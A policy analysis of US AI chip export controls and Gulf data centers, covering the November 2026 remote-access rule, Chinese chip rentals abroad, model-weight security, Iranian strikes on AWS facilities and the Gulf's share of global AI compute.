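A Chinese company that rents chips uploads its data, trains a model on someone else's servers and downloads the finished weights, while the chips stay where they are. BIS had long advised that supplying computing power this way was not an export, so the rental was normally legal even if the company could not have bought the chips.

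Most known examples of Chinese companies using American chips abroad are in Southeast Asia. In November 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that INF Tech, a Shanghai company, had arranged to use about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in a data center in Indonesia. The Financial Times reported the same month that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their newest language models in Southeast Asian data centers, and that this practice had increased after Washington blocked sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China. The Financial Times named DeepSeek as an exception that still trained its models in China.

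These reports do not give a total, so the share of Chinese AI that depends on foreign data centers is hard to estimate. The best evidence of their importance is one company's forecast. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) cites unnamed sources who said that Moonshot, a leading Chinese AI developer, expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses access to these data centers entirely. Moonshot has an interest in how outsiders see American controls, and the forecast assumes a complete loss of access, which the November rule does not impose. Even so, the forecast suggests that Moonshot could not easily move its work to chips in China.

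Some Chinese companies also acquired chips for their own data centers abroad. NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* reports that the Commerce Department left a loophole when it stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule in May 2025, and closed it a year later with guidance on Chinese companies' foreign branches. The guidance did not require data centers to stop using chips they already had, and it is unclear how many they received before it was issued.

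None of these reports describes a Chinese lab training models in the UAE. Alibaba has two data centers in Dubai, but that does not show that they contain restricted American chips. In 2024, G42 agreed to exclude Chinese customers from its Microsoft-run systems, and its 2025 license probably restricted remote access to its own chips as well. The UAE is still an obvious next place for Chinese companies to seek access to American chips, because it will have some of the largest clusters outside the United States and China.

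For Washington, renting chips to Chinese companies has some advantages over selling them. The cloud company can, at least in principle, see who its customer is, and it can end the service if the customer works for the Chinese military. But renting also gives Chinese companies access to chips they could not get permission to buy. They can apply to buy an H200, but by renting in Abu Dhabi they could use the much stronger GB300.

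### How the November 2026 rule works

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) added an end-use requirement, section 744.24, to the export regulations. A seller needs a license to supply advanced AI chips if it has "knowledge" that they will go into a data center that gives a significant volume of computing power to a company based in Macau or a D:5 country such as China. "Knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable, so a seller can't avoid the requirement by not asking who will use the chips. The requirement also takes into account the customer's ultimate parent and covers indirect access, so it still applies if a Chinese company rents through a subsidiary in Dubai or a middleman in Singapore.

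The rule's official text covers data centers "wherever located" and applies according to where their customers are based. Johnson instead describes the rule as adding restrictions on data centers in countries under arms embargoes, which would mean it does not affect the UAE.

"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP. BIS counts "linked data centers" together so that a cloud company can't stay under that figure by spreading a customer's work over several buildings. Morrison Foerster describes these as facilities that share resources, balance workloads and copy data between them as a single system. For example, if two sites in the UAE each give a Chinese customer 120 GB300s, each supplies 7.2 million TPP, which is below the threshold, but if the sites are linked, their total of 14.4 million is above it. This could matter a good deal in the UAE, which reportedly plans to replace its single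 large campus with several smaller sites.

The rule also covers chips delivered lawfully for another purpose. Export law treats a change in how an item is used inside a foreign country as a kind of transfer, even if the item doesn't move. If G42 installs chips for a hospital and later rents them to a Chinese lab above the threshold, it needs a license for that change. According to Morrison Foerster, the usual exemption for foreign-made products with a small share of American content does not apply.

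A data center that served such customers before November 19 has 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license. Under the rule, one that continues without a license will "face future export restrictions". This wording suggests why the rule can work even on chips BIS can no longer physically stop, since an operator that ignores it can keep its existing chips running but may not get the next generation. According to Morrison Foerster, the rule also contains "contestable assertions" about whether earlier deployments for Chinese customers were legal, so some operators may dispute their position.

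BIS left several kinds of Chinese use outside an outright ban:

- A data center may supply up to 12 million TPP without a license under this rule.
- The requirement does not apply to commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos that an online shop or social media company shows its users.
- Above the threshold, BIS will review applications case by case and may approve them.

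The exemption for recommender systems could be hard to enforce. ByteDance, for example, runs huge recommendation systems and also develops language models, and both can use the same Nvidia chips. If ByteDance switched the chips from recommending videos to training a chatbot, the exemption would no longer cover them, but an inspector who only counted racks might not notice. An operator would need to know what its customer's programs were doing, as well as who the customer was.

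A separate exemption frees American companies from the new license requirement only for chips going to Malaysia and the four other countries that BIS added to its list. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, notes that the exemption depends on monthly reports. It does not let Microsoft rent unlimited computing power to Alibaba, in Malaysia or anywhere else.

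### How much can a Chinese company still rent?

The threshold comes to about 760 H100s, but far fewer of the newest chips:

| Nvidia chip | TPP | Number that reaches 12 million TPP |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | about 2,400 |
| H100 or H200 | 15,832 | about 760 |
| GB300 | 60,000 | 200 |
| Rubin | about 140,000 | about 86 |

Two hundred GB300s, at two kilowatts each, would use 0.2 percent of the power in Stargate UAE's first phase. The Indonesian deal would have been well over the limit. If INF Tech's chips were GB200s, with a TPP of about 40,000 each, their total was almost eight times the limit.

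An amount just below the threshold is still useful. DeepSeek's technical report on V3, the model it released in December 2024, gives the full training run as 2.788 million hours on Nvidia's H800, a chip with the same arithmetic speed as the H100 but slower links. Spread over 757 chips, that comes to

2,788,000 ÷ 757 ≈ 3,700 hours

or about five months. A Chinese lab could therefore repeat a training run of that size without exceeding the threshold, although V3 was a very efficient model and the figure leaves out DeepSeek's earlier experiments. A run of 10²⁶ operations would take more than ten years on the same chips. The rule allows serious research but prevents a company from training a very large model at a single small site.

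The threshold also restricts running models less than training them, because TPP does not measure memory. A tenant with 757 H200s has more than twice the combined memory bandwidth of one with 200 GB300s, though both are within the limit. A Chinese company may therefore do better to rent the older H200s for work that depends on reading weights quickly.

A second uncertainty is whether each customer gets its own allowance. In its introduction, BIS refers to significant computing power going to "an entity", while Morrison Foerster describes services to "companies" in the plural. A large cloud could serve dozens of Chinese startups without a license if BIS counts each customer separately, but only a few if it adds them all together. Morrison Foerster suggests that companies comment on the threshold and on how BIS adds up computing power. The public can submit comments until January 19, 2027.

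### Did the July rule remove the limits in the UAE?

Critics of the July 2026 rule argue that it removed limits on Chinese companies' use of Emirati data centers, which was largely true when the rule took effect. G42 had been subject to license conditions, and the rule let it receive new chips without a license. According to the Federal Register text, G42 still had to meet the end-use requirements in Part 744 of the regulations, but in July those covered uses such as weapons programs and military intelligence, not a Chinese company training a commercial chatbot.

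Suppose a Chinese online retailer had asked G42 in September 2026 to rent it 5,000 GB300s to train a language model. The general rules would not have required a license unless G42 knew about a military use or the retailer was a restricted party. G42 might still have refused because of promises it had made to Washington or Microsoft.

The November rule closed most of that gap. Section 744.24 is in Part 744, so G42's license-free access doesn't exempt the company from it. The same 5,000 GB300s supply 300 million TPP, 25 times the threshold. G42 would now need a license before starting such a service, or by February 17 to continue an existing one.

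The rule applies equally to the eight American companies on the UAE list. In practice it may constrain them more than G42, because American courts can fine them and imprison executives who knowingly break the rules. G42's assets and managers are mostly beyond the reach of those courts, so Washington's main threat is to stop its supply of chips. That threat is strong for now because the deadline for existing services falls seven weeks before G42's license-free access is due to expire, and BIS can consider the company's conduct when deciding whether to renew that access.

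The Bureau of Industry and Security can also act against the country itself. It said it would watch for governments that tolerate evasion, and one of the penalties it listed was "downgrading the country’s status in the U.S. export control regime". Few countries have as much to lose from a downgrade as the UAE, which had joined the group of close partners only four months earlier.

The critics' claim fairly described the published rules from July 10 to November 18, 2026, but since then it has been true only of rentals below the threshold. No public evidence shows that a Chinese company took advantage of the earlier rules during those four months.

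### The monitoring that went with the licenses

The critics' argument about supervision is stronger. Requiring a license lets BIS ask questions before any chips arrive. For example, the January 2026 policy on chip sales to China, published in the Federal Register, requires applicants to list remote users. BIS never published G42's conditions, but they probably included similar requirements.

Those duties may have ended for chips already bought as well as for new purchases. A general provision of the export regulations releases exporters and foreign recipients from a license's conditions once the same goods no longer need a license. If that provision applies to G42, the conditions on the chips G42 bought under its November 2025 license ended in July 2026.

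The November rule does not fully replace them. It directs data centers to investigate their customers, including direct and indirect Chinese ownership, but an operator that stays under the threshold has no reason to apply for a license, and BIS may never see its customer list. The rule also requires reports on American companies' chips in Malaysia, while the July rule requires none for the UAE. At least through published rules, Washington therefore learns more about a shipment to Microsoft in Johor than about one to G42 in Abu Dhabi.

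Some supervision remains, through BIS's export control officer in the UAE and the monitoring system that G42 agreed to build for its clusters. If that system works, it could be better than a license condition, because officials could check who uses the clusters instead of relying on G42's reports. But the governments have not published its terms, so outsiders can't tell whether G42 could switch it off, whether it covers every cluster, or what happens if officials find a Chinese customer.

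### Theft of model weights

An American developer that runs its model in an Abu Dhabi data center normally has to store a copy of the model's weights there. To steal them, a thief would need to get into the system that stores them, recruit someone who already has access, or tamper with the servers. The thief needs only one copy, so storing weights in the Gulf raises the risk of theft if data centers there are easier to get into than those in the United States.

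*Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo et al., 2024), a report from the research organization RAND, identified 38 ways to attack an AI company's model weights and set out five levels of security against increasingly capable opponents. It concluded that protection against the most capable states would require much more investment over several years. This also applies to data centers in the United States. The particular concern in Abu Dhabi is that an Emirati company owns the buildings and employs people who can enter them, and that Emirati authorities could order the company or its employees to cooperate.

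There is no public evidence that anyone has stolen model weights from a Gulf data center. The first phase of Stargate UAE was not yet running in early December 2026, so its security has hardly been tested. The older allegations about G42 concern technology reaching Huawei. G42 has since removed its Huawei equipment, which closed off one possible way into its systems.

Developers can encrypt weights in storage and use a feature of Nvidia's recent chips that keeps them encrypted in the chip's memory. They can also limit how fast data leaves the building. If a cluster sends text to 10,000 users at 400 bytes per second each, its normal outgoing traffic is 4 megabytes per second, and at that rate a two-terabyte set of weights would take almost six days to leave:

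2,000,000 megabytes ÷ 4 ≈ 500,000 seconds

The operator would have time to notice. But a site serving a million users sends out a hundred times as much data, so the same file would take less than an hour and a half. A single limit for the whole site therefore offers less protection as the site grows, and a large data center needs separate limits on each group of servers. These limits don't stop someone from carrying the weights out on a drive.

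The US government has few specific rules on this, now that BIS has removed the AI Diffusion Rule's control on model weights, which was never enforced. The July rule does not set a security standard for models in the UAE either. Any such standard would have to come from the unpublished agreements or the developers.

OpenAI and other developers have a strong commercial reason to protect their weights, since a competitor could use a stolen copy to offer the same model. That may not be enough, because if China's armed forces obtained a model, much of the harm would fall on people other than the developer. The surest protection is to keep the most capable models out of any data center that can't protect them, and for now the companies decide whether to do that.

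## Can the Gulf build and protect the data centers it has planned?

The Gulf can probably build much of what it has planned but can't yet protect it reliably. G42 finished the first two buildings of the Abu Dhabi campus during a war in which Iran repeatedly hit Amazon's data centers in the region. Six months after the first strikes, Amazon gave up on recovering some of its customers' data. The war may also have eliminated the small financial advantage of building in the UAE rather than in the United States.

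### What the region offers and what it lacks

The UAE, Saudi Arabia and Qatar together plan 8 to 10 gigawatts of AI computing, according to the Middle East Institute's *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf’s Grand AI Plans*. Running 10 gigawatts all year would take

10 gigawatts × 8,760 hours ≈ 88 terawatt-hours

of electricity. In *The Compute Coalition*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) put the Gulf countries' total generation in 2023 at just over 800 terawatt-hours, so the plans would need about 11 percent of it. That is a heavy load for one new industry, though not an impossible one.

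Cheap energy is usually the first advantage people mention for the region, but it is probably overrated. GovAI's *Does the UAE Have an Advantage in Building Data Centers?* compared 100-megawatt sites in the UAE and the United States and found similar total costs, with cheaper energy in the United States. Electricity is also a fairly small expense, which Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate at less than 5 percent of an American AI data center's revenue.

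The Gulf's stronger advantage is political. Emirati officials can tell state-owned utilities to connect a data center first, while an American developer may have to deal with several utilities, a regional grid operator, regulators, landowners and local governments. Gulf states can also put their own money into a project when private investors hesitate.

Skilled workers are harder to supply. Just Security cites an estimate that only about 15 percent of the UAE's AI talent was educated there, compared with nearly 70 percent in the United States. Foreign engineers can leave if the country comes under missile attack. The UAE also imports its chips and much of its building material, and the war has disrupted its ports at Jebel Ali and Fujairah. Heat is a smaller problem. In the Carnegie model, a hot climate adds about $60 million in cooling costs over the life of a site worth roughly $10 billion.

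### The strikes on Amazon's data centers

On March 1, 2026, the day after the United States and Israel began their campaign against Iran, Iranian drones hit two UAE data centers belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. Another strike damaged a third center, in Bahrain, by landing nearby. AWS logged the first impact at 4:30 p.m. UAE time. Firefighters cut the power, and the water they used did further damage.

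AWS divides its UAE region into three "availability zones" so that customers who spread their work across them can keep running if one fails. The drones hit two. In the region, 109 AWS services failed or slowed down, according to Cybersecurity News' *AWS Middle East (UAE) Region Hit by Drone Strikes, 109 Services Disrupted* (2026). Banking, transport and food delivery apps also went down, according to EnterpriseAM. Moho Amer (2026) reported in *Drone Strikes Hit 3 AWS Infrastructure in the UAE and Bahrain* that by March 3, AWS had fully restored three services, including the network that delivers web content, while more than a dozen remained disrupted. EnterpriseAM reported that the UAE site was still down two and a half months after the attack.

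The damage was worse in Bahrain, where it spread to a second zone in April and took Amazon's whole cloud region offline. Iranian missiles hit the company's sites there again in July, after a ceasefire collapsed.

On September 15, AWS announced that it could not recover data that customers had kept only in Bahrain or only in one of the three UAE zones. Work continued on the other two UAE zones, and AWS said it would give its next update on Bahrain in early 2027 (Markovic, 2026, *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery*). Most customers had already moved their workloads elsewhere, using backups where they had them.

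Iran's Revolutionary Guard claimed the March strikes and said it had attacked Amazon for supporting the US military, according to Haranas (2026) in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*. It also told state media that it wanted to identify the data centers' role in enemy military and intelligence work. *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, a commentary from the London defense think tank RUSI, considers it highly unlikely that Iran knew whether the buildings hosted any military work. It suggests Iran may also have wanted to scare off investors and disrupt daily life. Military use can make a data center a lawful target if the military gain outweighs the civilian harm, but an attacker can hardly tell whose programs are running in a public cloud.

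The Guard then published a list of 29 technology targets in Bahrain, Qatar and the UAE, according to QOSHE's *Cheap Drones Complicate the Gulf's AI Boom* (2026). RUSI names Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle among the companies Iran threatened. All four share a $9 billion Pentagon cloud contract and can now bring AI chips into the UAE without a license. Iran therefore has especially strong reason to attack the companies Washington trusts most with chips in the UAE.

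Stargate UAE has also been threatened by name. A few days before a ceasefire in the spring, a Revolutionary Guard general published satellite imagery of the campus and said, "Nothing stays hidden to our sight," according to Responsible Statecraft. No strike on the campus has been publicly reported.

The war had no settlement by early December. A 60-day ceasefire signed on June 17 lasted little more than a week, according to Al Bawaba's *US-Iran ceasefire expires today* (2026). Both sides paused their attacks in late July. But at the start of December President Trump said he was no longer seeking an agreement, while Israel pressed for new military action, as Borbon, Nandkeolyar and colleagues (2026) report in *Middle East conflict*.

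### What the war does to the economics

Just Security's analysis of wartime costs draws on the model in *The Compute Coalition*, which shares two of its authors. The model estimates the value of a 100-megawatt data center in each of ten countries, counting twelve years of operation and its value afterward. Before the war, the UAE ranked first, with a data center there worth 3.5 percent more than the same one in the United States.

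Part of the reason was that the UAE takes two months less to connect a site (22 months against 24). But the Emirati figure is based largely on projections for a single project, Stargate UAE. In the model, a three-month delay costs an American site $178 million, so two months would be worth about $120 million, or 1.2 percent. The rest of the UAE's lead must come from other differences, such as taxes.

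| Scenario | Delay | Rise in non-IT construction costs | War insurance, share of capital cost per year | Value of a UAE site compared with a US one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the war | None | None | None | 3.5% higher |
| Short war | 6 months | 10% | 0.5% | 1.7% lower |
| Long war | 1 year | 20% | 1% | 7.8% lower |

The paper doesn't show how much each wartime assumption contributes, but a rough calculation is possible. PitchBook's *Iran War Raises New Risks for AI Datacenters* (2026) puts average construction costs at $10.7 million per megawatt, or $1.07 billion for 100 megawatts, before any chips. The Carnegie model takes computing equipment to be about 70 percent of capital costs, so the whole site would cost around $3.6 billion. The short-war assumptions then come to:

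| Assumption | How the estimate works | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|
| Six-month delay | The model's figure for a US site | $353 million |
| 10% higher construction costs | 10% of $1.07 billion | $107 million |
| War insurance at 0.5% | $18 million a year for twelve years, discounted at 6% | $150 million |

The delay makes up more than half the total. A site earns no revenue while it has no working chips, and a 100-megawatt site can earn nearly $200 million a month when it first reaches full capacity.

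The assumption about insurance is the most likely to be wrong, though. Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite a wartime price of $5 million for $100 million of coverage, ten times the rate in their short-war scenario. If that is a yearly price, two years of coverage would cost about as much as the six-month delay. Over twelve years, any premium above roughly 1.2 percent would cost more than the delay. They also quote the chief executive of an American power company asking who would insure a $20 billion facility that a $5,000 drone could destroy.

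The estimated delay, however, may have been too pessimistic for the one project that can be checked. G42 finished the first two buildings 19 months after the announcement of Stargate UAE. If they start running by March 2027, they will match the prewar estimate of 22 months despite the war. This is weak evidence about other projects, since Stargate UAE has the full support of the state and G42 started building before the fighting. A private developer that starts building now could take much longer.

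Customer demand could easily outweigh all of this. In the model, 5 percent more revenue raises a site's value by about 8.5 percent, so a company short of computing power might accept the penalty from a short war to get more capacity, but it would be less willing to accept a real chance of losing the building.

### Who has paused and who has continued

Pure DC, a British data center developer, paused its investment decisions on an expansion in Abu Dhabi. Brookfield, a large investment firm, said its $20 billion AI partnership in Qatar would continue as planned. Responsible Statecraft reports both decisions and adds that investors now demand higher returns. Fattah, El Chmouri and colleagues report in *Middle East’s data centre push endures under the cloud of war* that the Gulf governments are still going ahead with their plans.

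The Middle East Institute wrote in May that Iran had tried to make global investors nervous and that "it did not work". That claim seems too strong, given the pause at Pure DC and the price of insurance. It is more accurate for state-backed projects, whose owners can accept a lower return for political reasons. In *Iranian Attacks Need Not Change the Gulf’s AI Ambitions*, Soliman (2026) likewise objects to proposals to move AI work out of the region.

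Iran hit very few sites, which is one argument for staying. MEPEI's *Navigating AI in the Gulf* counts three affected in March out of 233 data centers across the Gulf, or 1.3 percent. But that average understates the risk to an American company, because Iran chose its targets by nationality. A campus of several gigawatts would also be far more conspicuous than most of the 230 data centers that were not affected.

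Emirati companies are meanwhile spreading their investments across countries. Semafor's *The risk-off sentiment in Gulf data centers may be overblown* reports that G42 has four times as much computing capacity in the United States as in the UAE, and that investors expect Europe to gain business as companies store data in more places. The UAE could therefore remain a large owner of data centers even if fewer of them are at home.

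### Air defense, hardening and dispersal

Air defenses can stop many drones and missiles, but the attacker's weapons are often much cheaper than the interceptors. According to RUSI, one of Iran's aims is to run down the Gulf's air defense stocks. By late July, concerns about dwindling munitions were reportedly limiting American plans too, according to Al-Monitor's *Iran says halts Middle East attacks as US holds fire* (2026). Even a successful interception can do damage. AGSI reports that shrapnel from an interception hit an Oracle building in Dubai.

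The UAE has considered putting data centers underground, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*. This would protect the chips from a small drone. It would give less protection to the power lines and cooling equipment, some of which has to stay on the surface, and a data center needs both to run. AWS lost service partly because its buildings lost power.

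The reported plan to replace the single Abu Dhabi campus with several smaller, hardened sites would limit the damage from any one strike. If G42 divided a gigawatt equally among five sites, a direct hit on one would take out a fifth of the capacity. But G42 would have to defend all five, and training one model across them would require very fast links. Answering users' questions is easier to divide, because each site can run its own copy of the model. Dispersal would therefore work better if the Gulf mostly runs models than if it trains the largest ones. It could also be expensive if it means redesigning sites already under way, since a six-month delay costs about $350 million per 100 megawatts on the Carnegie figures.

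Storing backups abroad is the cheapest protection, and it worked for most of Amazon's customers. Backups preserve data but don't replace lost computing power, and some countries' laws require certain data to stay within their borders. RUSI notes that the strikes weaken the case for such laws, because data stored only inside the country can be lost if the data center is destroyed.

### Do American data centers bring American protection?

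American data centers did not deter Iran from attacking the Gulf. Iran said it singled out Amazon because the company was American and worked with the US military. CSIS's *What the Iran War Is Costing Joint Gulf-U.S. Ambitions for AI* says the war has raised the question of whether alignment with Washington was "the cause of the threat, rather than the cure for it". Iran's explanation suggests that this alignment was at least part of the cause of the threat to the data centers.

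It is still unclear whether the data centers give Washington more reason to defend the Gulf, as some observers expected. They are usually compared to oil, and CSIS's *If Compute is the New Oil* points out that Iran and its partners once targeted pipelines and refineries and could now target data centers as well. But computing work, unlike an oil field, can be moved. AWS responded to the strikes by advising customers to move their work to other regions, and a company whose customers can do that has less need for military protection of its data centers.

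That could change as the sites grow. OpenAI could not quickly replace a gigawatt of scarce chips in Abu Dhabi, so it would have a strong reason to lobby for the campus's defense. Iran would also have a stronger reason to attack the campus. Lobbying would not guarantee protection, and the official statements on the May 2025 agreement covered keeping the technology secure but not defending the campus from missiles.

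Gulf governments are looking to each other as well as Washington for defense. On November 30, 2026, Saudi Arabia and Qatar signed a defense cooperation agreement, a week after Qatar secured its American chips.

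## Does computing power in the Gulf change the balance of AI capability?

Computing power in the Gulf has hardly changed the balance of AI capability so far. The chip licenses for the region made public before July 2026 cover about 0.4 percent of the world's AI computing power. Stargate UAE will add more when it starts running, but its tenant is OpenAI, so most of the capability it adds will be American. The Gulf states may well become important hosts for AI, but they are much further from making leading models of their own.

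### How the world's AI computing power divides

The most detailed public estimates come from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks chips, data centers and models. Its *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72 percent of the AI computing power added since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including the chips China makes itself. All other countries share the remaining 18 percent or so. Epoch used customs records and domestic production, so the shares reflect where chips went, regardless of who owns them.

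Estimates of China's share vary with the method. Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, but that figure leaves out smuggled chips. Epoch's median estimate is that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by then, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Adding the median would raise China's share to 8 to 9 percent, close to the customs figure. An older Epoch AI count of computing clusters, from May 2025, gave China 15 percent and the United States about three quarters. On every count, the United States has at least five times as much computing power as China.

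In *AI Chip Sales*, Epoch AI measures computing power in "H100-equivalents". It divides a chip's peak 8-bit speed by the H100's and multiplies the result by the number of chips. A GB300 equals about 2.5 H100s on this measure, compared with 3.8 if measured by TPP.

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates the world's AI computing capacity at around 20 million H100-equivalents, which fits Epoch AI's estimates of chip sales up to the end of 2025. Capacity has lately grown about 2.6-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. At that rate, it should reach roughly 50 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026.

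The licenses give a rough figure for the Gulf. Microsoft's cover the equivalent of 81,900 A100s in the UAE, and G42 and Humain could each buy the equivalent of 35,000 GB300s:

81,900 × 0.315 ≈ 26,000 H100-equivalents

70,000 × 2.53 ≈ 177,000 H100-equivalents

Together they come to about 203,000, or 0.4 percent of 50 million. The true figure could be higher, because other American companies have not published their totals and G42 has not needed a license since July. It could also be lower, because some of the licensed chips may not be running yet. It would have to more than double for the Gulf to reach 1 percent.

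UAE Preferred's *UAE Ranks Second Globally in AI Superpower Rankings* (2025) reported a far larger figure for the UAE, 23.1 million H100-equivalents from just over 188,000 chips. That is more than Epoch's total for the whole world, and it would make each chip as powerful as 123 H100s. The ranking came from TRG Datacenters' *The World's Top AI Superpowers in 2025*, which drew on an Epoch database of computing clusters. The database includes planned clusters, among them a later phase of Stargate UAE, so TRG probably counted much of the future campus as if it already existed.

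### From chips to megawatts

The Gulf states announce their plans in megawatts, while Washington's licenses count chips. To convert between them, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) puts the power of a GB300 server at 1,944 watts per chip and adds about 14 percent for other computing equipment:

1,944 × 1.14 ≈ 2,216 watts

35,000 × 2,216 watts ≈ 78 megawatts

This is "IT power", the supply to the computers alone. Cooling and other building systems typically add 20 to 40 percent, which brings the total to between 93 and 109 megawatts. Just Security's ratio of 35,000 GB300s to 100 megawatts is therefore about right for a whole site. At that ratio, the reported quota of 500,000 chips a year for the UAE would need

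500,000 ÷ 35,000 × 100 ≈ 1,430 megawatts

or about 1.4 gigawatts of new data centers every year. The quota would fill the five-gigawatt campus in three and a half years, not in the five years that two kilowatts per chip implies.

It is also unclear what counts as one chip. Nvidia uses the name GB300 for a module with one general-purpose processor and two AI processors, so 35,000 GB300s could mean 35,000 AI processors or 70,000. The price suggests the smaller number, since $29,000 per AI processor is not far above the $25,000 that Epoch AI assumes for an H100. If Commerce meant modules, the Gulf's share of the world total would be about 0.8 percent.

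### Next to the largest data center

The largest AI data center now operating is Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, which belongs to SpaceX's AI business. Epoch AI estimates its IT power at 1,246 megawatts. The table compares its computing power with that of the UAE's main projects. The estimates for the Abu Dhabi site come from Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE*.

| Chips or site | H100-equivalents | Compared with Colossus 2 |
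|---|---|---|
| G42's November 2025 license | 89,000 | 6% |
| Stargate UAE, first 200 megawatts | 253,000 | 17% |
| Reported UAE quota, one year of GB300s | 1,265,000 | 86% |
| Colossus 2 today | 1,475,000 | 100% |
| Stargate UAE at one gigawatt, projected for January 2028 | 2,021,000 | 137% |

Stargate UAE would therefore be larger than any site today if it reached a gigawatt, but it probably won't be the largest by then. OpenAI's planned site in Shackelford County, Texas, should have 4.2 million H100-equivalents by late 2028, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate*. Epoch bases its estimates on satellite images, permits and company statements. Its *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* says its power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 percent of the time. The sites Epoch tracked in September held an estimated 44 percent of the world's AI computing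 power, so it could have missed a large one.

The Gulf projects look bigger next to Chinese ones. Huawei's data center at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has computing capacity equivalent to about 81,000 H100 chips and 170 megawatts of IT power, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. The chips covered by G42's first license would provide slightly more computing capacity with less than half the power.

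The Gulf's chip allowances can also be compared with world sales. Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* gives figures for five large makers that total 4.5 million H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2025. At that rate, those makers sold as much computing power as G42's entire license allows in less than two days, and the reported quota of 500,000 chips would have been about 7 percent of a year's sales. If the world total grew from 20 million to 50 million H100-equivalents in 2026, the same quota would be about 4 percent of the increase.

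### What a year's delay costs

The quota shrinks from 7 percent to 4 percent without anyone taking a chip away from the UAE. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of newly sold chips doubles every nine months, so in a year it grows by a factor of

2^(12/9) ≈ 2.5

If a shipment arrives a year late with the same computing power, its share of new supply is therefore 2.5 times smaller. In the last quarter of 2025, 100,000 GB300s would have been 5.6 percent of world sales. A year later, they would be about 2.2 percent. G42 waited six months between the May 2025 agreement and its license, which at the same rate cut the share it could expect by more than a third.

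The financial loss is much smaller. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) estimates that a one-year delay would cost a 100-megawatt American data center more than $500 million, or just over 5 percent of its total value. The owner still collects most of the revenue later, but a government trying to keep up with its rivals can't recover the lost year in the same way.

The factor of 2.5 assumes that the late buyer receives the chips it ordered. A buyer that can switch to a newer model loses less. Epoch's projection for Stargate UAE implies that the later buildings will get about 1.75 times as much computing power per megawatt as the first two, so a building that opens a year late with newer chips could recover much of its lost share. G42's 2025 license did not allow this, because it set the limit in GB300 equivalents, but the July 2026 rule does.

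### Whose computing power is it?

A chip can be located in one country, owned by a company from a second and used by a company from a third. Epoch AI's customs figures count chips by location. Its ownership figures credit a rented chip to the cloud company, not the AI developer using it, as *AI Chip Owners* explains. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned about 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025.

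OpenAI hardly appears in those figures because it owns very little hardware. Yet it was using about 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). That is more than all Chinese companies together owned at the time, not counting the chips smuggled to them.

When the first phase of Stargate UAE opens, the UAE will host additional computing power equivalent to 253,000 H100 chips. The Emirati company G42 will probably own the chips, but OpenAI will use them.

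Because the site is in the UAE, the Emirati government has authority over its electricity and the law that applies there. As the owner, G42 collects rent and can choose what to do with the chips when OpenAI's contract ends. The operators, OpenAI and Oracle, control who can log in. But OpenAI, as the user, decides what the chips work on, so the site mainly increases OpenAI's AI capability. The first phase equals about 15 percent of the computing power OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. That share will be smaller now, since the company planned to roughly triple its spending on computing in 2026.

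Chips that G42 uses itself, however, add directly to Emirati capability. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said allies could buy AI chips "provided they’re run by an approved American data centre operator", as quoted in PC Gamer's *The US has approved billions worth of Nvidia GPU exports*. G42's own license that November already departed from that condition, and the July 2026 rule sets no numerical limit on the chips G42 can buy and run. The split between chips G42 rents to Americans and chips it keeps for its own work is therefore a better guide to the balance of AI capability than the size of the campus.

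Semafor's *Saudi Arabian data center firm races to export compute from NEOM* reports that DataVolt, a Saudi company, plans a 100-megawatt data center in the northwest of the kingdom to sell computing power almost entirely to other countries. The stated cost of around $1 billion is enough for the building but not for the chips. Epoch's figures for Stargate UAE, which include chips, are almost four times as high per megawatt.

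### Training a model and serving its users

In 2025, OpenAI used about half of its computing power for research and development, including training, and about half for serving users. The first phase of Stargate UAE could be used for either. If its chips ran at 40 percent of their peak 16-bit speed, they would perform 10²⁶ operations in less than 12 days.

OpenAI has better places than Abu Dhabi to train its leading models. Its site in Abilene, Texas, already has about four times as much computing power as the first phase in Abu Dhabi will have. The Texas site is also out of range of Iranian missiles, and training there keeps an unreleased model's weights in the United States. Abu Dhabi is better suited to serving users because OpenAI can move that work elsewhere if the site fails.

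The distinction matters less for OpenAI than for the UAE. If chips in Abu Dhabi answer questions that chips in Texas used to answer, OpenAI can use the ones in Texas for research, although customers whose data has to stay in a particular country limit how much work it can move. Engineers in the UAE who keep a cluster running for OpenAI learn valuable skills, but they don't learn how to make a better model. Epoch found that most of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments, not to final training runs. A country that wants to develop leading models therefore needs far more computing power than the final run takes, as well as researchers who know which experiments to try.

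### Could the Gulf become a third AI power?

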